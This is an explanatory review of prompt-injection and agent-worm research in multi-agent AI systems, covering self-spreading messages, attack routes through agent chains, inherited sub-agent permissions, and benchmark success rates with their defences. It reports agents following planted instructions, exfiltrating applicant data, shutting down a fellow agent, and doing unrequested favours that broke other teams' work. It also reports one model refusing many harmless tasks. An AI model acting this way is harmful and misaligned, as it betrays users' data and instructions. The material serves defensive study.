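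Gu and colleagues tested the effect of forgetting by changing the size of the agents' albums, which drop their oldest image when full. In one set of runs, the share of agents producing the harmful sentence in round 16 was 54% with albums of two images, 88% with six, and 78% with ten. The share was lower with ten than with six apparently because agents had more images to choose from when deciding which to show. An assistant with a very short memory would be safer in this respect but also less useful.

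The equation fits their simulations but omits much about real offices. It assumes that any agent can meet any other and that a recovered agent can be reinfected at once, whereas a software fix would protect agents permanently. The values of β and γ for a real company are also unknown, so the equation is better for comparing settings than for predicting an outbreak.

### Do newer models still pass messages on?

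*Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) repeated the Morris II email worm attack on a newer model than those first tested and found that it still worked. The repeat covered only Falcon3, an open model released in December 2024 that was hardly the best defended one available.

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested a much wider range in August 2026. They gave teams of six agents a shared coding project. In each team, they put a self-spreading idea into the standing instructions of one agent, which could only send messages. They counted another agent as affected if its saved notes clearly promoted the idea at the end. Two of the ideas were mostly harmless (the welfare of whales and of AI systems), and the other two were harmful (the dominance of one country and the supremacy of AI over people).

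The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The harmless ideas spread more widely. In one test, a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that was supposed to write ordinary code began building software to translate whale calls.

The immunity to AI supremacy offers companies limited reassurance, because an attacker's message need not contain anything that a model would recognise as dangerous. A message intended to make an office buy larger packs of paper, for example, resembles the whale idea more than the harmful ones on the surface.

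The idea's spread also depended on how the agents were connected. When the first agent could message only one colleague, which could then reach the rest, few agents took up the idea. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' standing instructions made them almost completely immune. The warning adds very little overhead, so it seems worth including, but it still relies on the model's judgement.

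The researchers also passed ideas along chains of up to ten agents. Software wiped each agent's conversation between sessions, so an idea could survive only in the agent's files. Ideas that had spread within a coding team often spread poorly along these chains. The researchers could make some that lasted all ten steps, but other messages changed as they spread. One started out about American technological dominance and ended up about the kind of computer the agents ran on. An attacker would have trouble using this method to deliver an instruction that depends on exact details, such as an account number, unless the agents copied it word for word.

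Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that these messages are "a real but currently limited risk". Most of the team belonged to Anthropic or its fellowship programme, and Anthropic's models did well in the tests with harmful ideas, but the researchers published their code and transcripts for others to check. A larger limitation is that they placed the idea in the first agent's instructions. An outside attacker would first have to get it to that agent through an email or a web page, so the results cover only what happens after that step succeeds.

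### Has one spread outside a laboratory?

Every case of spread described here occurred in an experiment, and it is unclear whether a self-copying message has ever spread among real companies' assistants. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Morris II as establishing "feasibility, not an uncontrolled worm observed on public email systems". This remark is about one study and is not based on a search for real cases.

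Open networks of agents do exist, such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where tens of thousands interacted at its peak. Papadopoulos and colleagues designed their chains to capture some features of such networks, but tested them in isolated environments. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research from 2022 to 2025, calls work on the risks of agents interacting "largely exploratory". A lack of reported outbreaks may therefore partly reflect how few people have looked for them.

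A worm that copies itself exactly should be easier for email providers to detect than a single planted email, because it would leave the same unusual passage in mail from many unrelated senders. Spam filters already search for this pattern.

### Would varied software stop it?

Differences between real companies' systems may well stop a worm early. A message from one company's assistant may reach a recipient who has a different assistant, or none. Even among assistants that use the same model, the search software can greatly affect how often they retrieve a malicious message. When Cohen and colleagues' assistant fetched 60% of a mailbox, Google's search model included the planted email 57.1% of the time, compared with 19.9% for a small open model. Permissions vary too, and an assistant that can read mail but not write or share anything cannot pass a message on.

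Extending Gu and colleagues' equation shows how much this might help. Suppose only a share s of all agents can carry the message. The share that can still catch it is then s − c instead of 1 − c, and the message dies out when s is no more than 2γ/β. In the case that settled at 75%, this threshold is 25%, so the message would die out if at least three-quarters of the agents could not carry it.

But this protection is weakest inside a company. Employers usually give their staff the same assistant, and colleagues email one another often, so s may be close to 100% within an office even if it is small across the economy. Cohen and colleagues name Microsoft Copilot and Gemini for Google Workspace as email assistants that meet their conditions for a possible target, but they tested neither because they feared releasing a worm.

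Using different models does not fully prevent the spread either. Gu and colleagues tested a population in which half the agents used LLaVA-1.5 and half used InstructBLIP, and almost all of both kinds were affected. However, they had prepared the image for both models, which made the test easier than one with an unfamiliar model. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) also studies propagation across agent platforms, again in controlled research environments.

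Companies with different assistants may also share places where those assistants read and write, such as public code repositories, even if the companies never email each other. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a review of published attacks, describes AgentHopper, a demonstration attack that spread between AI coding assistants through code repositories.

A shared platform does have one advantage for defenders. Its vendor can repair it for every customer at once, which would lower β in the equation for all of them. But the repair for EchoLeak took about four months. If a round lasted one working day, a message growing by 30% a round would go from one assistant to about 190 in four weeks. Microsoft would presumably work faster if it saw a worm spreading, but a company that requires approval before its assistants send anything would not have to wait for the repair.

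## Controlled tests of agent chains

A self-copying message has to pass between agents repeatedly, but an attacker who wants one wrong payment or one company's contracts needs an instruction to get through a few agents only once. Adding agents could make this harder, because any of them may drop or refuse the instruction, or easier, because each new agent brings its own tools and sources and follows instructions from the others. Unlike public disclosures, controlled tests include a count of failed attacks.

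### Fourteen routes into six agents

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) built a system to analyse American companies' financial filings. An orchestrator assigned work to five other agents, which fetched documents, ran calculations, analysed the results, checked them against regulations and produced the output. The agents had standing instructions to reject unauthorised requests. An attack counted as successful if it made an agent act outside its permitted role.

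Researchers tested 14 routes of attack, with 50 attempts on each, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Attacks succeeded in 19% of attempts when a user typed in the instructions, 43% when the instructions were in documents and tool results, and 31% when they were in messages from one agent to another. Attempts to disrupt the orchestrator's coordination succeeded 28% of the time. The overall success rate was 31.2%.

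These rates are probably higher than a company would see with any one of the three models, because Paul and Nandy report the worst result of the three for each route. They also rewrote failed attempts to get past the standing instructions, as a determined attacker would. All three models date from 2024.

It is also unclear whether the 31% success rate for messages between agents accounts for attempts that fail to fool the sending agent. If it covers only cases where the sender has already been fooled, an outsider who starts with a planted document would succeed about 13% of the time (0.43 × 0.31).

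### What the four defences did

Paul and Nandy then added four defences that don't rely on the models' judgement of their instructions:

- Message signing gives each message a cryptographic signature and a record of the agents that contributed to it.
- Filtering checks every message that enters or leaves an agent for its format, its length and signs of planted instructions.
- Role limits stop an agent from using tools that its role doesn't need, whatever the model asks for.
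- Traffic monitoring looks for unusual patterns in who sends what to whom.

| Defence | User input | Documents and tool results | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's coordination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standing instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filtering | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Role limits | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Traffic monitoring | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
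| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

With all four in place, the reported overall rate fell to 4.2%. However, the category rates in the last row average only about 3.2%, even when weighted by the number of routes. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile with 50 attempts per route. Messages between agents had four routes, or 200 attempts, so their rate should be a multiple of 0.5%, but neither 2.8% nor 1.2% is. The large drop is probably real, but the figures don't seem accurate to a decimal place.

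The results for message signing and filtering are the most surprising. A legitimate agent that passes on a supplier's text can still sign its message. The record of contributors could help if receiving agents refused instructions that came from a document, but Paul and Nandy describe them as setting aside only unsigned messages. Filtering had no effect on attacks between agents, even though it inspects every message.

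With role limits, no agent used a tool outside its role, but 34% of the attacks through documents still worked, presumably by misusing tools the agents were allowed to use.

The defences added 225 milliseconds (4.7%) to a job that normally took 4.8 seconds. False alarms could be a bigger problem than the delay. The filter's classifier wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless content, and a typical job involves 15 messages. If that rate applies to each message independently, about 30% of jobs would have at least one false alarm (1 − 0.977^15). Paul and Nandy give no figure for ordinary tasks completed with the defences on, so the effect on normal work is mostly unknown.

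They also used a fixed set of attacks, which they had refined against the standing instructions but not against the new defences. They acknowledge that an attacker who adapts could do better, and cite a review in which adaptive attacks beat leading defences more than 85% of the time.

### Requests from a fellow agent

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether models are more willing to help other agents than people. They tried three ways of getting 18 models to run a harmful program. The request came from a user in the first test and from a planted document in the second. In the third, an agent read the document but had no tool for running programs, so it passed the job to a second agent that had one. Of the 18 models, 17 ran the program for the user, 15 ran it because of the document, and all 18 ran it when the other agent asked.

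A model counted as vulnerable if it ran the program at least once in up to 18 runs, so the 100% is the share of models that ever failed, not the chance that a given request succeeds. The claim that models accept requests from other agents that the same models otherwise refuse also rests on only three models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 had resisted the request when it came from the document, and only Llama 4 had also resisted it when it came from the user.

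Trust in fellow agents is one explanation, but the request also changed before it reached the second agent. The planted text pressured the model to comply, which may have made the text look suspicious, while the first agent passed on only the command. In addition, the second agent's only job was to carry out what the first one sent. A cleaner test would have a user and an agent send the same plain command to the same model.

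Lupinacci and colleagues repeated the tests on three models with a narrower tool, meant only for checking network connections. The user and the document could still make an agent run the harmful command through this tool. But when the request came through another agent, the attack failed on all three models because the second agent picked out the one detail its tool needed and ignored the rest. The attack worked on all three again when the tool had more options. A hand-off can therefore make a system safer if the receiving agent has a narrow job and a narrow tool.

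Nobody seems to have repeated this study on 2026 models. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) still cites it for "100% compliance" with malicious requests from other agents, without mentioning that one success was enough to count as compliance.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest newer evidence. In its benchmark, an orchestrator hands office and travel tasks to specialist agents, and each model faced 949 attack cases. Without added defences, the attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases on GPT-4.1 and 24.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which were also in the older study of 18 models. The rates for the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 were 0.0% and 1.5%. These low rates call for some caution because the attacks did not adapt to the models. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks with no attack present, so it may have avoided some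 attacks only by refusing the task.

Newer models may resist planted text better without being any more sceptical of other agents. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes pairs of agents that, with no attacker involved, did each other favours outside the intended workflow and sometimes broke the work of absent teams. GPT-6-Luna refused in only 7.5% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 2.0%, although they took no action in another 34.5% and 50.5%, respectively.

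Trust between agents can also undo a defence that works for each agent separately. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave three agents a safeguard that keeps outsiders' text away from the part of the agent that plans its steps. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and the applicant database contained a planted instruction. The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their plans. But the orchestrator included the summary, which contained the planted instruction, in its assignment to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole assignment as its user's request, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

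Attacks rarely succeeded in the benchmark when every agent had the same safeguard. The success rate was 0.5% on GPT-4.1 and 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every successful attack got through at a hand-off between agents.

### What a new agent inherits

Some agents can create others to do part of a job. Cai and colleagues studied what the new agent receives in OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent. The new agent starts with its parent's instructions, chat history and tool settings, and can fall back on the parent's logins. By default, it can also use every tool except those for managing conversations.

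In one test, the researchers told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever a message contained a certain word. They then had it create an agent to tell jokes about history. Nobody gave the new agent the rule, but it read out the file when the word appeared.

A planted instruction could reach a new agent in the same way, without anyone having to send it. The agent receives its copy of the parent's memory when it is created, so it may keep following the instruction even if the company later finds the planted text and deletes it from the original.

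Inherited permissions are a separate problem. An outsider who later reached the joke-teller could use its tools even if it had received none of its parent's memory. Cai and colleagues got a newly created agent to run system commands unrelated to its first task. In another test, an agent that reported Bitcoin prices shut down a fellow agent when told to, although only their shared parent should have had that power. In a company, an agent shut down this way might be the one that checks the others' work.

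In these demonstrations, the researchers planted the instructions themselves and gave no success rates. They saw the same behaviour with models from five other vendors, which supports their view that the surrounding software is mainly at fault.

Two other systems, Hermes and Agent Zero, pass less text to new agents. Each new agent starts with a description of its role and whatever its parent agent includes, so planted text spreads only if the parent includes it. Cai and colleagues attribute this difference to the two systems having fewer features, so a later version could easily lose the advantage.

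They propose fixing a new agent's permissions when its parent creates it, and never letting a parent grant permissions it doesn't have itself. They would also label sections of memory so that a joke-telling agent, for example, gets only the sections it needs, and have agents check a shared list of withdrawn instructions before acting. They explain how these measures would have blocked their attacks but do not report testing them. The labels would also have to be correct, which is difficult if planted text looks like an ordinary note about the task.

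### Small tests on common frameworks

Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, found less spread between agents. They used AutoGen, a framework for building groups of agents, to put three agents and a human participant in a group chat. One agent had a secret and instructions to keep it. Attempts to extract the secret mostly failed. In one case the agent revealed it, but the other two agents did not repeat it.

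They also tested agents connected through A2A, a standard for messages between agents. A main agent passed requests to others, one of which held a secret. A single request for the secret failed in all five runs, but repeating it up to 15 times worked in three of five. Depending on the wording, a request for a protected file succeeded in anywhere from none to all of five runs.

In a separate test, GPT-4o and a Gemini model had to choose an agent to book plane tickets. Between agents with similar functions, the models chose the one with the more favourable description about 98% of the time. An outsider who can add an agent to the directory that models choose from might therefore attract work without fooling any of the agents already in it.

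The group chat and most of the A2A tests ran on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, with three to five runs each. With so few runs, an attack's failure in every run is weak evidence of safety. An attack that works 30% of the time would fail five times in a row about 17% of the time (0.7^5). A model this small may also fail to repeat a secret because it cannot follow the conversation.

Qiao and colleagues observed that when one agent in the chat broke its rules, others often did too. They conclude that using several agents amplified the weaknesses they had found in single ones. Their results don't really show this, since every agent in those tests had received the planted instructions and each may have failed separately because of them.

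### The sum for three hand-offs

Suppose text planted by a supplier has to pass from an agent that reads mail to one that plans orders, then to one that makes purchases, then to one that pays invoices. If the text has a 50% chance of getting through each of these three hand-offs, its chance of reaching the last agent is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If the chance at each hand-off is 25%, the overall chance is about 1.6%.

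There is some evidence that text gets lost in this way. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) tracked marked facts through groups of agents running on GPT-4.1 mini. Between 96% and 100% survived when agents could pass them directly, compared with 50% and 78% in two arrangements that needed several hand-offs. More facts were lost where an agent had to combine messages from several others. This is a fault rather than a security measure, because the supplier's real prices would disappear just as easily.

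*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) found a similar decline within a single agent. Planted text succeeded in 60% of trials when it appeared at the first step, 20% at the second and 10% at the third. The agent was less likely to reach the later text, and less likely to follow it when it did. It reached the text in only seven trials at each of the later two steps, so the exact figures are uncertain.

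Multiplying the chances of passing each hand-off gives the chance of passing the whole chain only if the hand-offs are independent. Suppose all the agents in a chain with three hand-offs use the same model, and half of all planted texts fool that model every time while the other half never do. Each hand-off, tested separately, would let 50% through, and multiplying gives 12.5% for the chain. But a text that passes the first hand-off would pass the other two as well, so the chain also lets 50% through. If instead half the texts pass each hand-off 90% of the time and the rest pass 10% of the time, about 36.5% get through all three, still nearly three times 12.5%. An attacker who can practise on the same model will also choose a text that passes more often.

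The calculation also fails when agents share memory, because text can then skip hand-offs. If the mail agent saves the supplier's text in notes that the paying agent reads, the text passes between agents once instead of three times, and its chance of getting through goes back up to 50%.

Agents can also share a single call to the model. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) tested simulated household robots controlled by a central program that sent all their observations to GPT-4o-mini together. Text planted in one robot's observations could change what the other robots did. Giving each robot its own call to the model made the attacks less successful but didn't stop them entirely. The researchers ran each attack only five times, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

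An attack is more likely to succeed if it can take several parallel paths. If the supplier's text can take ten separate paths, each with a 12.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 74% (1 − 0.875^10). At 1.6% per path, it is about 15%. Sending ten different emails down the same chain would have the same effect. These figures also assume independence, but here a shared weakness lowers the overall chance of success. If one text fails on every path for the same reason, the extra paths don't help the attacker.

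### Which agents talk to which

*MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measured how the arrangement of agents affects the damage from false messages. In its customer-service test, five or six agents decided on refunds and similar requests, and each agent saw only the records its role required. The researchers replaced the messages on one channel with false information. This turned a correct decision into a wrong one in about 35% of cases when the agents formed a chain, and in about 10% when every agent could message every other.

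More connections helped because an agent could compare the false message with information from elsewhere. The attack succeeded even less often, at most 7% of the time, when agents debated a question that all of them could see. Adding agents therefore seems to help much more when they can check a claim independently than when they have to rely on one agent for it.

The connected group may lose its advantage against a persistent attacker. A five-agent chain has four channels, while the fully connected group has 20. If an attacker tried every channel and the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 82% of the time in the chain and 88% in the connected group. Across the arrangements they tested, Li and colleagues found that 20% of channels accounted for 59% of the successful attacks, so a company that can't check every message could start with those channels.

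Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, studied groups in which one hostile agent tries to persuade the others of its opinion. Their formulas give how much of the group's average final opinion comes from the hostile agent. The table applies them to a case where the other agents give equal weight to their own starting opinion and to what they hear.

| Position of the hostile agent | Share in a group of 6 | Share in a group of 50 |
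| --- | --- | --- |
| At the centre, with all messages passing through it | 58% | 51% |
| In a group where everyone talks to everyone | 31% | 4% |
| At the edge, connected only to the centre | 23% | 3% |

The formulas put the three positions in this order for any group of three or more agents. Abedini and colleagues report that their model closely matched how language-model agents behaved in experiments. Adding honest agents dilutes the hostile agent's influence unless the hostile agent is at the centre. In a company's system, the orchestrator is usually at the centre, and Paul and Nandy aimed more than half of their 14 routes at it.

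Dilution protects only decisions that agents make together. If the purchasing agent can place an order alone, the supplier has to convince only that agent, even if the other 48 would reject the order.

### Changing one thing at a time

More agents can therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on what else is added with them. The table uses the earlier chain that ends with the paying agent, in which each hand-off lets through 50% of planted texts. The percentages are invented for comparison and assume that hand-offs are independent unless stated otherwise.

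| Change to the chain | Chance that the text reaches the paying agent |
| --- | --- |
| None | 12.5% |
| One more hand-off | 6.3% |
| The mail agent and the paying agent share a memory | At least 50% |
| The paying agent inherits more permissions | 12.5%, but it can do more harm |
| A check at one hand-off stops four in five texts | 2.5% |
| The same check fails on the texts that fool the agents | Up to 12.5% |

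A good check works better here than an extra agent, and it doesn't garble the supplier's real prices. A check that uses a fixed rule, or at least a different model, is less likely to share the agents' weakness. Some loss of usefulness is hard to avoid. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents with more trust in one another completed more tasks but also exposed more data and drifted further from their permissions.

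Where the check is placed also matters. If it inspects only the messages between the mail agent and the planner, it misses text that travels through shared memory. Checking the payment itself, by comparing its amount and account with the supplier's contract, would work whichever route the text took.

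## How often current models follow planted instructions

The 50% chance at each hand-off in the supplier example was invented. In tests, the best real models follow planted instructions far less often, but a single model's rate can vary widely from test to test. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, followed them in 0.2% of attempts on one benchmark and in 10% of cases on another.

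### Attacks from public contests

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, offers prize money to people who can plant instructions that work. It reports that in one three-week contest, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. An attempt counted as a success only if the model did something harmful and hid it from the user.

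The Gray Swan benchmark reuses attacks from contests like this one. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several model developers. The July 2026 version had 1,130 attacks, chosen because they tended to work on more than one model. They covered 28 scenarios in which an agent wrote code, used tools or operated a computer through its screen. Each attack aimed at serious harm, such as stealing data or moving money.

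Anthropic published the July results in the system card for Opus 5, the safety report that accompanies a new model. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and in 2.0% with up to 15. The 15-attempt rate was 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

By September the benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and about 1,800 attacks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives Opus 5 a rate of 4.8% within 15 attempts, more than double the model's July figure. Harder attacks are probably the main reason, because GPT-5.6 Sol's rate also rose, to 27.0%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The conditions had also changed slightly, because Anthropic now kept its filters against cyber and biological misuse on, and these passed some requests to Opus 4.8. Scores from different versions of the benchmark are therefore not comparable.

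Fable 5.1 did best in September. Attacks on it succeeded 0.1% of the time on one attempt and 1.0% of the time within 15. These rates are based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, so the true rates could plausibly be a third of those measured or more than twice as high. The small number of scenarios adds further uncertainty. July's test had 28, so a single scenario in which attackers always succeeded would have added 3.6 percentage points to a model's rate, more than Opus 5's entire rate.

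Fable 5.1's average combines success rates that differ by how the model was used. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 4.1% of cases when the model operated a computer through its screen, in 0.3% when it wrote code, and in none when it used tools. An office assistant that reads mail through a connector is closest to the tool-use cases.

Anthropic tested its models without their special protections against injection, while rival models ran as sold, possibly with protections on, which may have put Claude at a disadvantage. However, the results may also make Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 look safer than they are, because nobody wrote the benchmark's attacks to target them. Anthropic leaves out models that contestants did target, since attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than the rest. This makes the ranking fair, but a criminal who wants to attack Fable 5.1 will tailor the attack to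 it.

### Attacks in office tasks

In November 2026, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reported much higher rates for many of the same models. PromptArmor, a company that works on the risks of AI vendors, started with GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic professional tasks. PromptArmor's software added attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found in real products. The tasks are typically long. One example is analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy.

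| Model | Gray Swan, July, within 15 attempts | Gray Swan, September, within 15 attempts | FrontierBreach, November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | – | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | – | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | – | – | 91.4% ± 4.0 |

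All the FrontierBreach rates are consistent with 210 test cases per model, and the margins of error are about the width expected for that number. If so, Opus 5 failed 21 cases and GPT-6 Astra failed 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 4 Carbon failed only five, which is less likely to be due to chance.

PromptArmor promotes FrontierBreach partly by citing how often the attacks work, so it has a reason to prefer attacks that succeed. Anthropic benefits from low attack success rates for Claude. These interests could affect which tests each company runs and which results it publishes, even if both are honest.

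### Why Opus 5 does worse on FrontierBreach

The number of attempts doesn't explain the gap. FrontierBreach's results are labeled "k=5", which probably means the attacker gets five attempts at each case. Gray Swan's attackers had 15, yet succeeded less than half as often against Opus 5. If the label instead means that PromptArmor averaged five runs, the gap is wider, because the 10.0% is then comparable to the single-attempt rates of 0.2% and 0.4%.

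A lack of safeguards also doesn't explain why the rate was higher in FrontierBreach than in Gray Swan's results, because Anthropic's July test already ran without safeguards.

Effort settings might explain a little of the difference. PromptArmor ran every model at medium effort, which limits how much a model reasons before it acts, whereas the Gray Swan tests used extended thinking. In a separate coding test from September, Opus 5 followed 2.68% of planted instructions with thinking and 3.61% without. Thinking does not always lower the rate, though. For Opus 4.8 in July, it cut the rate in coding from 17.44% to 7.03% but raised it in web browsing from 17.8% to 31.5%.

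That leaves the attacks and the tasks, which probably account for most of the difference. PromptArmor argues that older benchmarks use outdated attacks and overly simple tasks. The September rise in Opus 5's Gray Swan rate supports the point about outdated attacks. Long office tasks may also be harder to defend, because an agent that takes figures and directions from a dozen documents has more trouble telling which directions belong to the job. Running Gray Swan's attacks in PromptArmor's tasks, and PromptArmor's attacks in Gray Swan's tasks, would help separate the two effects.

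In both tests, attacks succeeded much less often against Opus 5 than against GPT-5.6 Sol, but the size of the gap varied. The success rate against Sol was ten times as high in July, between five and six times as high in September, and just over three times as high on FrontierBreach. A company choosing between the two models can rely more on their ranking than on any of these ratios.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

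The calculation for parallel paths through a chain of agents also applies to repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded less often than they would have if each attempt had the same independent chance of success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an earlier Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Independent attempts with a 4.7% success rate would have succeeded 38% of the time within ten and 99% within 100. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Opus 4.6 without safeguards, with attackers succeeding 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200.

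| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | If attempts were independent | Reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The reported figures are lower because the failures are concentrated in some scenarios. Suppose attacks on Opus 4.5 never succeeded in 37% of scenarios and succeeded 7.5% of the time in each of the others. The average success rate would be 4.7%. At least one of ten attempts would succeed in 34% of scenarios, and at least one of 100 in 63%, almost exactly as reported. Other mixtures would fit too, but all of them need some scenarios to be much safer than average and others much more dangerous.

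This is only partly reassuring, because an attacker with 100 attempts is almost certain to succeed in the dangerous scenarios of this example. The safe scenarios may not be completely safe either. If Opus 4.5 failed in them once in 5,000 attempts instead of never, the attacker's overall success rate after 100 attempts would rise by less than one percentage point, which would be hard to detect in the test. But an attacker with 10,000 attempts would succeed in 86% of the safe scenarios.

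In Anthropic's July tests of computer use, Opus 5 followed planted instructions in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times. All of these successful attacks came from one of the 14 scenarios, where attacks worked about 7.5% of the time. The average would greatly understate the risk for a company whose own use resembled that scenario.

### Attackers who adapt

In his talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Andy Zou faults existing benchmarks for using tasks fixed in advance and attacks that don't adapt to the model. Anthropic likewise warns that a model may do well against known attacks but remain vulnerable to new ones. It has stopped reporting results on an older Gray Swan benchmark because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Adaptive attacks have also defeated published filters that looked strong against fixed attacks.

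Anthropic therefore uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves with practice. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gives it 200 attempts at each scenario against the new ones. The September results, with thinking on and without Anthropic's detectors for planted instructions, put the models in a surprising order:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
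| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 |

Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1 more than three times as often as against Opus 5, even though Fable 5.1 had done better on the benchmark of contest attacks. One possible reason is that Anthropic's misuse filters passed some of Fable 5.1's requests to Opus 4.8, an easier target. On the contest benchmark, this happened in about half of the coding runs. The rerouting is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If Opus 4.8 handled half the requests and failed at its July rate of 7.03%, Fable 5.1 itself would have had to fail about 11.5% of the time to produce the overall rate.

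Shade's success rate against Opus 5 had also risen since July, from 0.56% to 2.68%, while its rate against Sonnet 5 hardly changed. These shifts make it risky to call any model the most resistant without naming the test.

Anthropic says the Shade test deliberately favours the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and repeated failures may expose them. Both points are fair for an agent that a company built for itself, but they are weaker for a widely sold assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, because anyone can buy a licence and practise attacks in private, as the researchers who found EchoLeak could.

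Figures from different developers are even harder to compare. VentureBeat pointed out in June 2026 that one company's published score measured resistance to known attacks in a single setting, while another's measured how often each attempt by an adaptive attacker succeeded. Google had published no figure for Gemini 3. Tests by outsiders fill some of this gap, and a later Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, came first on one of them, FrontierBreach.

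### Training models to resist

Part of the improvement comes from training models against simulated attackers. OpenAI used self-play to train GPT-Red, a model rewarded for finding attacks that work on other models. OpenAI then trains its main models to resist those attacks while still completing the user's task.

In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The failure rate therefore fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. On the Gray Swan benchmark, it fell only about threefold, from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Some of this difference arises because the Gray Swan figures allow 15 attempts. Some may also arise because GPT-6 Astra trained against GPT-Red, the attacker in OpenAI's tests, and so should do best against it.

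The results for the smaller GPT-5.6 models are a stronger reason to doubt OpenAI's internal test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports average failure rates on that test of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, making Luna the safest. On Gray Swan's July benchmark, which used attacks written by people, the order was reversed, with 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

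*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, because many of the attacks repeated one another. Variety therefore matters more than the number of attacks in both training and testing, since a benchmark with 1,800 attacks based on 20 underlying ideas tests only those 20 ideas.

An attack rate means little without the share of ordinary work that the model completed under the same settings, as Claude Fable 5's refusals in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests illustrate.

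### Is a low rate good enough?

No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of Anthropic's 129 browsing scenarios. The Decoder based its article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* on this result. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), found the model's resistance to injection more exciting than any of its other scores.

The zero result is for Opus 5 with two safeguards, one that inspects what the model reads and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, the model followed 3.70% of planted instructions and failed at least once in 11 scenarios. Each scenario allowed only ten attempts. Even if the 129 scenarios were a fair sample of real browsing, a result of zero would be consistent with failures in up to about 2.3% of scenarios. According to Anthropic's September card, the attacks in its browsing test were developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.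 The result is still a large improvement on the 31.5% for Opus 4.8 without safeguards, but it doesn't show that the problem is solved.

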